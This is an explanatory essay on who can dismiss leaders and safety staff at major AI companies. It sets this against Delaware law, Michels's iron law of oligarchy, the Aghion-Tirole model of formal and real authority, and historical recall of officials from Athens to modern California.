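# Can AI company leaders and safety staff be held to account? Removal rights, boards and internal review

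## Who can dismiss whom in an AI company?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems. At each company, a few executives decide which models to train, how much to test them and when to release them. They take advice from safety staff, the employees who test models, assess their risks, design safeguards or advise on release. Corporate governance is the rules and habits that determine who can appoint, supervise and dismiss these executives and staff.

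A removal right is the legal power to dismiss someone from an office, such as director or chief executive. In an ordinary company, shareholders can remove directors, directors can remove the chief executive, and the chief executive and the managers below can remove nearly everyone else. Several AI companies have changed this arrangement, some to shield their leaders from investors who might put profit ahead of safety, and others to keep a founder in charge.

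The right to remove someone is only part of holding them to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an "actor" has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a "forum", the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition also fits companies, where the chief executive is an actor and the board is a forum. To hold the chief executive to account, the board has to get information about what he or she did, judge it, and be able to impose consequences.

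Under this definition, a consequence only has to be possible, so a board that has never dismissed anyone may still be holding its chief executive to account. Besides dismissal, Bovens includes fines, public disgrace and vetoes. Vetoes matter a good deal in AI, where the decision at stake is often whether to release a particular model. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman or audit office can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. Similarly, a company's internal reviewer who cannot impose consequences can report to a board that can.

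Publishing safety tests informs the public but does not by itself hold a company to account, because no particular body has the job of questioning the results and none can penalise the company for them. The right to dismiss the chief executive is also not enough on its own. A board that learns about the company's models only from the chief executive has little idea when to use that right.

### Removing directors and officers under Delaware law

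OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* applies to them. Under that law, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors. The directors usually choose the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), although the statute leaves the method to the board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules).

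Shareholders can also remove the directors they have elected. By default, a majority of the voting shares is enough to remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. Directors cannot remove one another. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, restated that rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. A chief executive who is also a director can therefore remain on the board after it dismisses them as chief executive.

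Shareholders have no direct power to dismiss officers by default. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) describes a 2015 Court of Chancery ruling on a fight at Westech Capital. John Gorman, the majority stockholder, amended the bylaws so that stockholders could dismiss officers, used the new bylaw to dismiss the chief executive, Gary Salamone, and took the job himself. The court struck down the bylaw and the dismissal because such a power would unduly constrain the board's ability to manage the company. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* explains that stockholders can still hold the power to remove officers if express language in the certificate of incorporation, rather than a bylaw, reserves it for them.

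Most charters contain no such language, so a majority shareholder who wants a new chief executive normally has to replace the directors and rely on the new board to make the change. How long this takes depends on whether the board is staggered. Delaware lets a company divide its directors into two or three groups whose terms end in different years. With three equal groups, a third of the seats come up at each annual meeting, so someone with most of the votes needs two meetings to win most of the board. The gap between meetings can be 13 months, according to *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016).

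A staggered board also makes directors harder to remove before their terms end. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders need cause, which courts have generally taken to mean something like serious misconduct or neglect of duty. They probably couldn't remove a director early for honestly misjudging the danger of a model. Large American companies have mostly moved away from staggered boards this century, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic plans to adopt one after most of its co-founders have left and their special share is gone.

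Delaware law also lets a company's charter give a particular class of shares the right to elect certain directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause, even if other shareholders hold most of the company's votes.

### Company forms and share classes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic's stated purpose, which Willison (2026) found in its incorporation documents, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This legally allows directors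 to reject a profitable product because it is dangerous, but it doesn't change who can dismiss them, and the people outside the company whom the purpose is meant to benefit have no vote.

Nonprofit control goes further because a nonprofit has no shareholders. If it holds the right to appoint a company's board, investors cannot vote the directors out. OpenAI began under this arrangement. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that the directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman returned within days. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

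Founders most commonly keep voting control through a special class of shares. Under a dual-class structure, founders and other insiders typically get 10 or even 20 votes per share while ordinary shareholders get one, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares and gets *k* votes for each, while everyone else gets one vote per share. The founder then has *kf* votes to the others' 1 − *f*, and so can win any majority vote when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). That threshold is just over 9% of the shares at ten votes per share and under 5% at twenty.

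Under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, a company is a "controlled company" if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a filing for its stock market listing in June 2026, such a company can opt out of having a majority of independent directors, fully independent committees for pay and for nominating directors, and yearly reviews of those committees' work. Other listed companies must have these protections. The exemption removes some of the people best placed to question a chief executive, in the very companies where shareholders cannot do it themselves. SpaceX and Anthropic both use the exemption, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that nominates its directors.

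### Five companies compared

The table shows who can dismiss the chief executive, who can dismiss those people, and so on up the chain. Google DeepMind and xAI are parts of larger groups, so their chains include the parent company.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can remove the directors | Who has the deciding votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's own board |
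| Anthropic | The company's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats, shareholders for the other three | The trust for the majority, the co-founders for the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management for the head of DeepMind, Alphabet's board for Alphabet's own chief executive | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree |
| Meta | Meta's board | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg |
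| xAI | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares | Class B holders for just over half the seats, all shareholders for the rest | Elon Musk |

In the last column, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body whose stated job is to protect a mission. When Anthropic listed on 19 November, a trust still elected four of its seven directors and the co-founders cast 50.1% of the votes on the other three, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly; NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust exercises its authority by choosing directors.

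At the other three companies, founders have the last word.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls more than 61% of the shareholder votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The board has the formal power to dismiss him, but he could vote out the directors who tried.

**Alphabet.** Alphabet's executives can replace the head of Google DeepMind without shareholder approval. Alphabet's own leadership depends on Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have long held just over half of the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome.

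**SpaceX.** Elon Musk's rocket company acquired xAI in February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its charter goes further than Meta's arrangement by allowing only holders of the ten-vote Class B shares to remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Musk owns most of those shares. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), investors who objected before the listing wrote that he could be fired only if he voted against himself. They put his share of the votes at 79% and his share of the equity at 42%.

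Meta's directors have more power over their chief executive than SpaceX's do, though the difference is smaller in practice than on paper. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, and he would then need some time to replace them. During that time other people would run the company, and the reasons for the dismissal might come out. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so the Delaware cases do not bind it, but its charter gives the power to remove the chief executive to shareholders instead of directors, and Musk holds most of the shareholder votes. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* describes this arrangement as unlike almost anything in earlier major public offerings.

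Outside shareholders can still make proposals and complain. At Meta in 2025, a proposal related to human rights won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg, according to ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). His 61% of the votes would have defeated it even if every other shareholder had supported it. Barchart reports that Meta's shareholders voted down a slate of outside proposals in May 2026, and Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* lists a request for one vote per share among them. At SpaceX, shareholders need to hold 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, before they can sue on the company's behalf.

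Defenders of founder control argue that it lets a founder pursue a long-term vision without interference from investors who want quick returns. This argument has some force for AI, since a founder with secure control could delay a risky model even if the share price fell, but that founder could also release the model against all advice. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an American association of large shareholders, accepts as a compromise special voting rights that expire seven years after a company lists, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. SpaceX's special voting rights have no such time limit, and CII (2026) objected in a letter to the company, arguing that unequal votes tend to entrench management and damage shareholder value over the longer term.

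### Safety staff as checkers and as people to check

Managers hire safety staff and can dismiss them, in most of the United States at any time and for any lawful reason. But few directors can work out for themselves whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, or whether its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, so boards depend on the staff who ran the tests. In Bovens's terms, safety staff supply much of the information a board needs to judge its chief executive.

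Safety staff can also make what they know public. When Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do. Leike had no power to remove anyone, but he could tell the public something about OpenAI's priorities that the company was unlikely to publish itself.

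Safety staff also make judgements, some of them as consequential as anything the chief executive decides. They choose which dangers to test for, decide when a test has been thorough enough, and advise that a remaining risk is acceptable. They can get this wrong through haste or a shared blind spot, and if they own company stock, they stand to gain from a release. So they too need a forum to answer to, made up of people who can follow the technical argument and are free to reject it.

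Delaware law makes that second need more pressing. It fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees whom they reasonably believe to be competent and whom the company selected with reasonable care. The rule is sensible, because no board could function if its members had to redo every analysis. But if a safety team wrongly reports that a model is safe, and the directors believe the report in good faith, the law gives them little reason to ask for a second opinion.

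## Why might leaders escape control even when they can be voted out?

A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still never feel able to do it. The classic explanation comes from the study of political parties. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels argued that a small leadership ends up ruling every large organisation, however democratic its rules. This is known as the iron law of oligarchy.

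Michels drew most of his examples from socialist parties and trade unions, especially the German Social Democratic Party, where he was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). These organisations were a hard test of his claim because they were committed to equality, elected their officials and, on paper, could dismiss them at any time.

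### How elected officials become hard to remove

Michels begins by arguing that large organisations have to delegate. A thousand members can hardly meet often enough to run anything, ten thousand cannot do it at all, and members cannot each look into every dispute. Early labour organisations tried to control their delegates closely, for example by choosing them by lot or making them carry signed instructions, but gave this up as the work became harder.

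A union secretary who negotiates wages needs to know some law and write a good letter, and unions began to examine candidates on both. In 1906 the German party opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Of 141 students whose careers Michels reports, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour. The party got the competent officials it wanted, but Michels thought that such schools also unintentionally widened the gap between leaders and members. Officials who spent all their time on budgets, foreign policy and parliamentary procedure came to understand things that members with other jobs could not follow, so the members had to rely on summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry.

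Skilled leaders are hard to replace. A successor would need years to learn the work, and removing a widely admired leader would hurt the party's public standing. Michels concluded that "the leader's principal source of power is found in his indispensability." He wrote that members sometimes saw plainly that a leader was acting against the party's principles but kept him anyway, because they could not think of anyone else to do the job.

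Leaders could remind followers how much they depended on them by offering to resign. In 1864 a member named Vahlteich proposed changing the rules of the General Association of German Workers. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, told the association to protect him from such friction or he would leave, and it expelled Vahlteich. Otto von Bismarck repeatedly offered his resignation to Emperor William I, who could not run the empire himself. Robert Michels accepted that some leaders made these offers sincerely, but he thought the effect was the same because followers still had to give in or manage alone.

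One of Michels's examples of leaders defeating their followers is weaker than he made it sound. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after falling out with party members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. Those voters were a much larger group than the party's members, and they may simply have agreed with the deputies.

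Leaders also had power over information and appointments. In parts of the German party, local leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and the members present rarely objected. Leaders pressed colleagues they suspected of rebellion to write only for the party's official papers. When young socialists started their own movement, the party and the unions set up a committee to guide it and took eight of the twelve seats. Potential rivals therefore depended on the people in office for an audience and often for a position.

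Michels granted that members' right to dismiss their leaders restrained those leaders to some degree, but he thought that these pressures together made the members' supremacy "purely illusory".

Michels conceded more than the word "iron" suggests. He wrote that a party cannot do without leaders but can change them. This usually happens when a new leader wins the members over, and seldom because the members act on their own. Leaders who fear a rival therefore keep a close eye on what members want. Michels also observed that leaders had less control over well-off followers than over poor ones, and that wider education made people more able to control those above them. Jacobin, though critical of Michels overall, accepts the milder claim that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional officials.

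Apart from the point about size, this argument applies rather well to the board of an AI company. Most directors have other jobs, and they would struggle to find another chief executive who could keep the support of investors and researchers. The staff who brief them usually work for the chief executive, whom the directors are supposed to supervise. But a board is small enough to meet together, and its members have a legal duty to pay attention.

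### Experts and amateurs

In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber described a political master facing a trained civil service as a "dilettante" facing an "expert". He thought this was true of kings and parliaments, and even of a people with the right to remove its officials.

Being hard to replace gives power mainly to people who are free to leave, such as AI researchers with offers from rival companies. Weber argued that being indispensable is not enough to give anyone power, because otherwise slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. This is a good objection, but it mostly doesn't apply to Michels's examples, Lassalle and Bismarck, who could leave as slaves could not.

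Weber thought that officials owed their position to knowledge and protected it with secrecy. In a passage reprinted in *Weber* (Harper's, 2009), he wrote that officials fight a parliament's attempts to learn things through its own experts or from interest groups, because they prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and therefore powerless. He accepted that some secrecy was justified, for instance in diplomacy and military matters, but thought that officials carried it much further. AI companies similarly have good reason to hide how to get round a model's safeguards, and they can give the same reason for withholding test results that are merely embarrassing.

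Weber expected secrets to be even safer in private business, where the owner's books were harder to get at than a public authority's files. He also thought business people knew their field better than any official who tried to regulate them, because their mistakes cost them money.

Weber did see ways for a master to keep some control. Rulers surrounded themselves with councils in which one expert could check another. A constitutional king, who could draw on public criticism, often controlled his officials better than an absolute monarch who heard only from the officials themselves. For example, Frederick the Great's administration ignored his decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, dismissing them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber also thought monarchs gained a good deal of strength from the supply of ambitious people waiting for promotion, because they could replace a difficult official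 with one of them.

### A model of who really decides

Michels and Weber both described people who had the right to decide but did not control the decision. Following Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), economists now call the right to decide "formal authority" and control over the decision "real authority". Their model shows how people with formal authority need information to have real authority too.

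An overseer and a subordinate, such as a board and its management or a chief executive and a division manager, have to choose one project from several, or none. At first all the projects look alike, and at least one would be very bad for each of them, so both investigate rather than pick blindly. The overseer has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. A higher probability takes more effort, and the effort rises more steeply as the probability approaches one.

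The overseer has formal authority throughout. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is not informed but the subordinate is, he recommends the project he likes best and she approves it, since on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides in practice with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the subordinate is nearly always informed (*e* = 0.9) and the overseer's chance of being informed falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

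| What happens | Probability if *E* = 0.6 | Probability if *E* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer is informed and chooses | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Only the subordinate is informed, and he in effect decides | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Neither is informed and nothing goes ahead | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The subordinate's share of the decisions more than doubles, although nobody has amended a charter or transferred a single right.

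How much this hurts the overseer depends on how far the two want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole measure this with α, the fraction of her best possible payoff that she can expect when he gets his favourite project. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect a fraction *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α of her best payoff overall. If α is 0.9, the fall in *E* lowers that fraction from about 0.92 to 0.83, which she might not notice. If α is 0.3, the fraction drops from about 0.71 to 0.34. So a board that shares its chief executive's aims loses little by being uninformed, but it may need information to find out whether it shares them.

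In the model, an overseer who looks into everything has more control, but the people below her discover less. The subordinate works harder to find good projects when he expects his recommendation to stand, so *e* rises as *E* falls. (The table holds *e* at 0.9 for simplicity. If it rose, the subordinate would decide even more often than 81% of the time.) This trade-off applies to choices where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Where everyone already knows what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking simply makes people behave better. Directors of an AI company face both kinds of problem. Nobody knows in advance how best to test a new model for unfamiliar dangers, but checking that staff ran the tests they promised is closer to an audit.

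Several things lower *E* without anyone intending it. An overseer with too many subordinates has little time for each. When several owners share the benefits of checking, each may leave the work to the others. In a version of the model where delay costs money, the overseer makes only a cursory check if the product will soon be obsolete, as many AI models will be. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

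Their account of communication helps explain why Weber's officials are secretive without assuming that the officials love power. Suppose the subordinate knows something that would make the overseer's investigation easier. If he tells her, she is more likely to become informed and overrule him. Let β be the fraction of his best payoff that he can expect when she chooses. He gains by telling her only if β is greater than *e*. If *e* is 0.9, he has to expect more than 90% of his best payoff from her choice. A very capable subordinate therefore has little reason to inform his overseer unless they agree about nearly everything.

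An uninformed overseer can sometimes keep some control. In the basic model, she approves whatever the subordinate suggests because his favourite project never leaves her worse off than no project. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a variant in which one project he might propose would do her real harm. She can then refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project, provided she can verify that evidence when she sees it. This variant is closer to the release of a dangerous AI model than the basic version is. It suggests that a board that knows little should require proof of safety before it approves a release, instead of waiting for somebody to prove danger.

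### When is dismissal worth it?

So far the overseer has approved or rejected projects before they begin, but dismissal usually comes later. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement called "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate can go ahead without permission and the overseer can stop him afterwards at some loss to herself. Their examples include impeaching a president and ousting a company's management in a takeover. The overseer steps in only when she would lose more by letting him continue.

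A simple test applies the same idea to dismissing a chief executive. It is an illustration and not a finding from any study. Let *q* be the chance, as the board sees it, that keeping the chief executive will lead to serious harm, *H* the size of the harm that dismissal would avoid, and *K* the cost of the dismissal itself. The board should dismiss only if

*q* · *H* > *K*

Suppose the board puts *q* at 0.2 and, in the same units, *H* at 100 and *K* at 10. The expected harm is 20, which is more than 10, so the board should dismiss the chief executive. Then most of the staff announce that they will leave if the chief executive goes, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Losing them might destroy the company, so *K* rises to 50. The expected harm is still 20, so the board should no longer dismiss the chief executive. The threat has raised the probability of harm that *q* must exceed to justify dismissal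 from 10% to 50%. If *K* rose above 100, the board could not justify dismissal even if it were certain of the harm.

After the threat, the board has the same evidence and legal powers as before, but its right to dismiss has no effect. Lassalle's offer to resign worked the same way, except that it threatened one man's departure rather than a whole staff's. A chief executive who understands the test also knows how much expected harm the board will tolerate, which is up to 10 when *K* is 10 and up to 50 when *K* is 50.

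Bad information can keep the board from acting even without a walkout. If the true chance of harm is 0.2 but the chief executive's reports lead the directors to believe it is 0.05, they will see an expected harm of 5, which is less than *K* even at its original 10, and do nothing. Bad information and walkouts need different remedies, because solving one leaves the other in place. Independent testers might correct the board's estimate of *q*. A successor whom the staff respect would lower *K*, much as Weber's monarchs gained from having candidates in waiting.

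The test is crude because it treats *H* as fixed and adds up costs that fall on different people. A walkout could shrink *H*, because if the staff moved to a competitor and built the same system there, dismissing the chief executive would have avoided little harm. The company, its investors and its employees bear most of *K*, including the employees' loss on their shares, while much of *H* may fall on the public. A board that cares mainly about the company will therefore count only part of *H* and dismiss too rarely. This is one argument for giving the right to dismiss to a mission guardian, a body that can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. It is supposed to count all of the harm, though it still has to deal with the walkout.

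### How iron is the law?

The best-known test of Michels's claim is a study of American printers. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset noticed as a student in 1943 that the International Typographical Union was an exception to the claim. The union was large, but its two organised parties regularly fought elections and took turns in office. In 1956, Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman published *Union Democracy*, a book about how the union managed this.

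Lipset (1988) wrote that the union's very existence showed that the iron law "was not made of iron". He and his colleagues interviewed ordinary members in New York, the chairmen of printing shops and the leaders of both parties. They sampled whole shops so that they could compare men of similar backgrounds in different surroundings, such as large and small shops. The basic sample had only 434 men, but the differences were large and consistent. Men with similar personal traits took part in union politics differently depending on the group around them.

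The conditions that kept the two parties alive were unusual. Printers had similar incomes and status, according to *Union Democracy as a Foundation for a Participatory Society* (Langford, 2015), so an officer who lost an election could presumably return to the trade without losing much of either. Printers also spent a lot of time together outside work. Their clubs, shop organisations (called "chapels") and groups of friends spread news about the union and gave future leaders some practice. The union had grown out of local unions that valued their independence, and each party was quick to expose the other's misconduct. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* lists further conditions from the book's closing summary, including the union's laws and values, fair access to political resources, and beliefs that kept members divided into lasting camps.

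Lipset and his colleagues did not think any one of these factors was decisive. Their methods could not have settled the question because, as AcaWiki points out, they mostly compared two factors at a time, which does not show how much each contributed. A comparison by Jorrat suggests that social mixing among printers, at least, is not sufficient. Printers in Córdoba, Argentina, also mixed socially, though more loosely and without formal clubs, and this drew them into union politics, yet a single group permanently controlled their union.

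Langford recounts that the three researchers thought the printers' circumstances were so peculiar that other unions had little hope of copying them, and that they called their conclusions almost as pessimistic as Michels's. Even if the printers disprove Michels's law, an exception that depends on so many conditions is some evidence of a strong tendency for leaders to escape control.

Later research was more encouraging. It described unions where the leadership's opponents had positions or support that the leadership did not control. David Edelstein and Malcolm Warner studied 51 American and 31 British unions and looked closely at two British ones with lasting oppositions, the mineworkers and the engineers. In both, full-time officers of roughly equal standing competed for promotion, regional bodies had some power of their own, and rules limited what national officials could do. Judith Stepan-Norris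 found that rival leaders in a large local branch of the American car workers' union could keep going partly because two outside organisations, the Communist Party and a Catholic trade union association, backed them.

Other critics doubt that anyone can test the law. In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), Darcy Leach complained that Michels never clearly defined oligarchy or said what evidence would count against him. A follower of Michels can call an organisation an oligarchy if it keeps the same leaders for decades, and can still do so if it replaces them by saying, as Michels did, that one small group has displaced another. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued that Michels overlooked how members keep rebuilding democracy after leaders erode it, so an iron law of oligarchy would need a matching iron law of democracy.

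Democracy is no easier to measure than oligarchy. *Union Democracy* (Strauss, 1991) reviews several tests that researchers have used. Most unions pass a purely legal test because their constitutions provide for elections. Some researchers count contested elections and defeated officers, but leaders may win unopposed either because everyone is afraid of them or because everyone is satisfied. Others ask whether leaders do what members want, which is hard to establish. These measures can give different results. When John Anderson studied 95 local unions of Canadian municipal workers, he found no significant link between how close the elections were and how much influence members had.

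Strauss preferred to ask whether members could run for office and speak against the leadership without fear of reprisal, and whether they could reach the voters. He thought oligarchy was avoidable where a core of active members watched the leaders and where some staff were at least partly independent of those leaders.

His test suits companies well, because the number of dismissals does not show whether a board is satisfied or frightened. It is more useful to know what a director would lose by opposing the chief executive, and whether that director could get information and support from someone whose job does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

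## What has the power to recall leaders achieved elsewhere?

Michels doubted that a right to dismiss leaders did ordinary members much good, but other people thought it so important that they built governments around it. An office is revocable if the people who granted it can take it back before the term ends. In politics this power is usually called recall, and voters in several countries have had it long enough for there to be a record of its use.

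### Audits, votes and exile in Athens

Classical Athens supervised its officials more closely than most modern states do. In *The Constitution of Athens*, Aristotle describes the system in the fourth century BC. The Athenians chose most officials by lot but elected their generals and a few others. Ten times a year, every 35 or 36 days, the citizens' assembly voted on whether the officials were doing their duty. A general who lost the vote was removed from his post and tried. The court fined him or punished him in some other way if it found him guilty, and he returned to his post if it acquitted him. The assembly could therefore act on a suspicion, knowing that a court would examine the case properly and could reverse the removal.

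Auditors also checked officials' accounts, both during the year and when they left office. For three days after an official passed his audit, anyone could accuse him by writing the charge on a whitened tablet and handing it to an examiner, who sat in public during market hours. A convicted embezzler had to repay ten times what he had taken. With that penalty, an official who stole would lose money on average if his chance of being caught was more than one in ten.

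Ambitious or rich men could abuse these checks. Pericles first made his name by prosecuting Cimon, a leading general, over his accounts, and a commander named Anytus lost the outpost of Pylos but escaped punishment by bribing the jury. Aristotle still approved of leaving such judgements to the people at large. He thought money and influence corrupted small groups, which would include an AI company's board, more easily than large ones.

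Ostracism, a vote to exile someone for ten years, required no charge. Once a year the assembly decided whether to hold such a vote. According to Aristotle, the Athenians adopted it as a precaution because Pisistratus, an earlier popular leader and general, had used his position to make himself tyrant. At first they exiled friends of the tyrants, but within a few years they were exiling anyone who seemed too powerful. Ostracism could therefore remove a dangerous man who had broken no law, but it also threatened anyone who was merely prominent.

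### Delegates under instruction

The best-known modern argument for revocable office is Marx's *The Civil War in France* (1871), on the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that ran Paris for about two months that year. Its councillors, police and other officials could be dismissed at short notice, and everyone in public service was to earn a worker's wage. The Commune also sketched a plan for the rest of France, in which villages would send delegates to district assemblies, which would send delegates to Paris. Each delegate would carry formal instructions (a *mandat impératif*, or bound mandate), and whoever had sent him could recall him at any time.

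Marx defended the power to recall leaders by comparing voters to employers. He wrote that companies generally put the right man in the right place and promptly correct their occasional mistakes. The comparison fits an owner who watches the work every day better than it fits part-time directors who depend on the manager's own reports.

A bound mandate is harder for voters to use than recall, because they have to know in advance which questions will come up and how to answer them, rather than waiting to see what a delegate has done. A delegate who meets an unexpected question has to go back and ask the voters or else disobey. The Commune's plan also put district assemblies between villagers and the national delegates, so the villagers could not have dismissed those delegates themselves. The French army crushed the Commune before anyone could try the plan.

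A century earlier, Edmund Burke had argued in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) against binding representatives to their voters' instructions. Bristol had just elected him to Parliament along with a colleague who said that his own will ought to be subservient to the voters'. Burke agreed that a representative should work hard for his voters and put their interests before his own, but said that he also owed them his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke would have sided with the voters if politics were only about whose will should prevail. But he thought that good political judgement depended on knowledge available only at the centre of government, as the editor's note in Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings* explains.

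Burke acted on this view and annoyed voters in Bristol, partly over trade with Ireland. By 1780 he could not have won there again, so he withdrew. He kept his independence because his patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat.

Burke's argument has obvious force for AI companies, whose insiders know things that outsiders do not. But it assumes that they use this knowledge for other people's benefit, and somebody has to be able to check that. Burke was also arguing against instructions from voters, who could still reject him at the next election. Threatening to recall someone over a single decision works much like an instruction.

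### What voters would need to know

According to NCSL's *Recall of State Officials*, supporters of recall see an elected representative as the voters' servant and want a way to deal with representatives who are unresponsive or incompetent. They hope recall will remove bad leaders, deter misconduct and keep leaders close to the people they serve. Voters need different information for each of these aims.

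To remove bad leaders, voters have to tell bad leadership from bad luck. Suppose that one leader in ten is bad, and that a visible disaster happens under half of the bad leaders and a tenth of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. After a disaster, the probability that the leader is bad is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36

Voters who dismissed every leader after a disaster would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. They would do better if they could find out whether the leader had ignored warnings.

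Voters can deter misconduct without knowing which officials are good or bad, provided that officials expect them to discover misconduct often enough. An official has a selfish reason to behave if the chance of discovery, multiplied by what he would lose, is greater than what he would gain. Dismissal is a milder penalty than repaying ten times the money, so discovery has to be more likely if dismissal is the only penalty.

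Keeping leaders close to voters' views is the most demanding aim, because voters need to have an opinion on the question being decided. Most people can form one about a road closure, but far fewer can say how much testing a new AI model needs. Burke's objection is strongest on technical questions like this.

### What became of recall in the soviets

The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, admired the Commune and adopted recall for the soviets, the elected councils in whose name they governed. The 1918 constitution gave voters the right to recall their deputies at any time. But that same year the Bolsheviks dissolved some city soviets where rival parties had won elections, and within a few years they had suppressed those parties.

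Later Soviet constitutions kept the right of recall, and it remained in law for about seventy years, but voters had no means of removing the leadership. The Communist Party controlled nominations, and until the late 1980s ballots normally had one candidate for each seat. Voters could not use recall to bring in an opponent, and they had no free press or independent organisation through which to campaign for one.

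### How often American recalls succeed

American voters have used recall more freely, mostly against local officials. Organisers usually have to collect a set number of signatures before a vote. The table combines California figures from the state's Secretary of State with national figures from Ballotpedia (2026), which tracks American elections, and its newsletter (Ellis, 2026).

| Officials and period | Targeted | Faced a vote | Removed |
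|---|---|---|---|
| California state officials since 1913 | 182 attempts | 11 | 6 |
| State and local officials across the US, 2025 | 395 | 61 | 46 |
| State and local officials across the US, first half of 2026 | 329 | 34 | about 27 |

Most recall attempts fail before anyone votes. In 2025 only 12% of targeted officials lost their jobs in a recall election, but 75% of those who faced a vote did. Only campaigns with a good deal of support get that far, so the 75% does not mean that voters will remove almost anyone. Another 22 officials resigned after campaigns against them had begun, so counting only the votes slightly understates the effect of recall. Ballotpedia's *2025 recall success rate behind 15-year average* (2025) reports that an average of 17% of targeted officials were removed from 2010 to 2024, with a high of 27% in 2011 and a low of 5% in 2021.

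Only four state governors have faced a recall vote, according to Rutgers University's *Recalling Governors*. Voters removed Lynn Frazier of North Dakota in 1921 and Gray Davis of California in 2003, and kept Scott Walker of Wisconsin in 2012 and Gavin Newsom of California in 2021.

Davis lost his job 11 months into his second term, during an electricity crisis and a growing budget deficit. Ellis reports that 8.9 million people voted, 20% more than in the election for governor a year earlier, and 55% of them voted to remove him, so the recall was not decided by a small group. But the voters may have been wrong about the cause of the electricity crisis, because energy traders had made it worse by manipulating the market.

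The campaign against California Governor Gavin Newsom shows how much a failed recall can cost. California requires signatures equal to only 12% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, while many states require at least 25%, according to the Hoover Institution's *What is a recall petition?* Newsom's opponents gathered 1.72 million valid signatures, helped by extra time that courts allowed because of the pandemic. Newsom then won 62% of the vote. The election cost taxpayers about $200 million and the two campaigns another $100 million, Wolffe (2026) reports in *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*.

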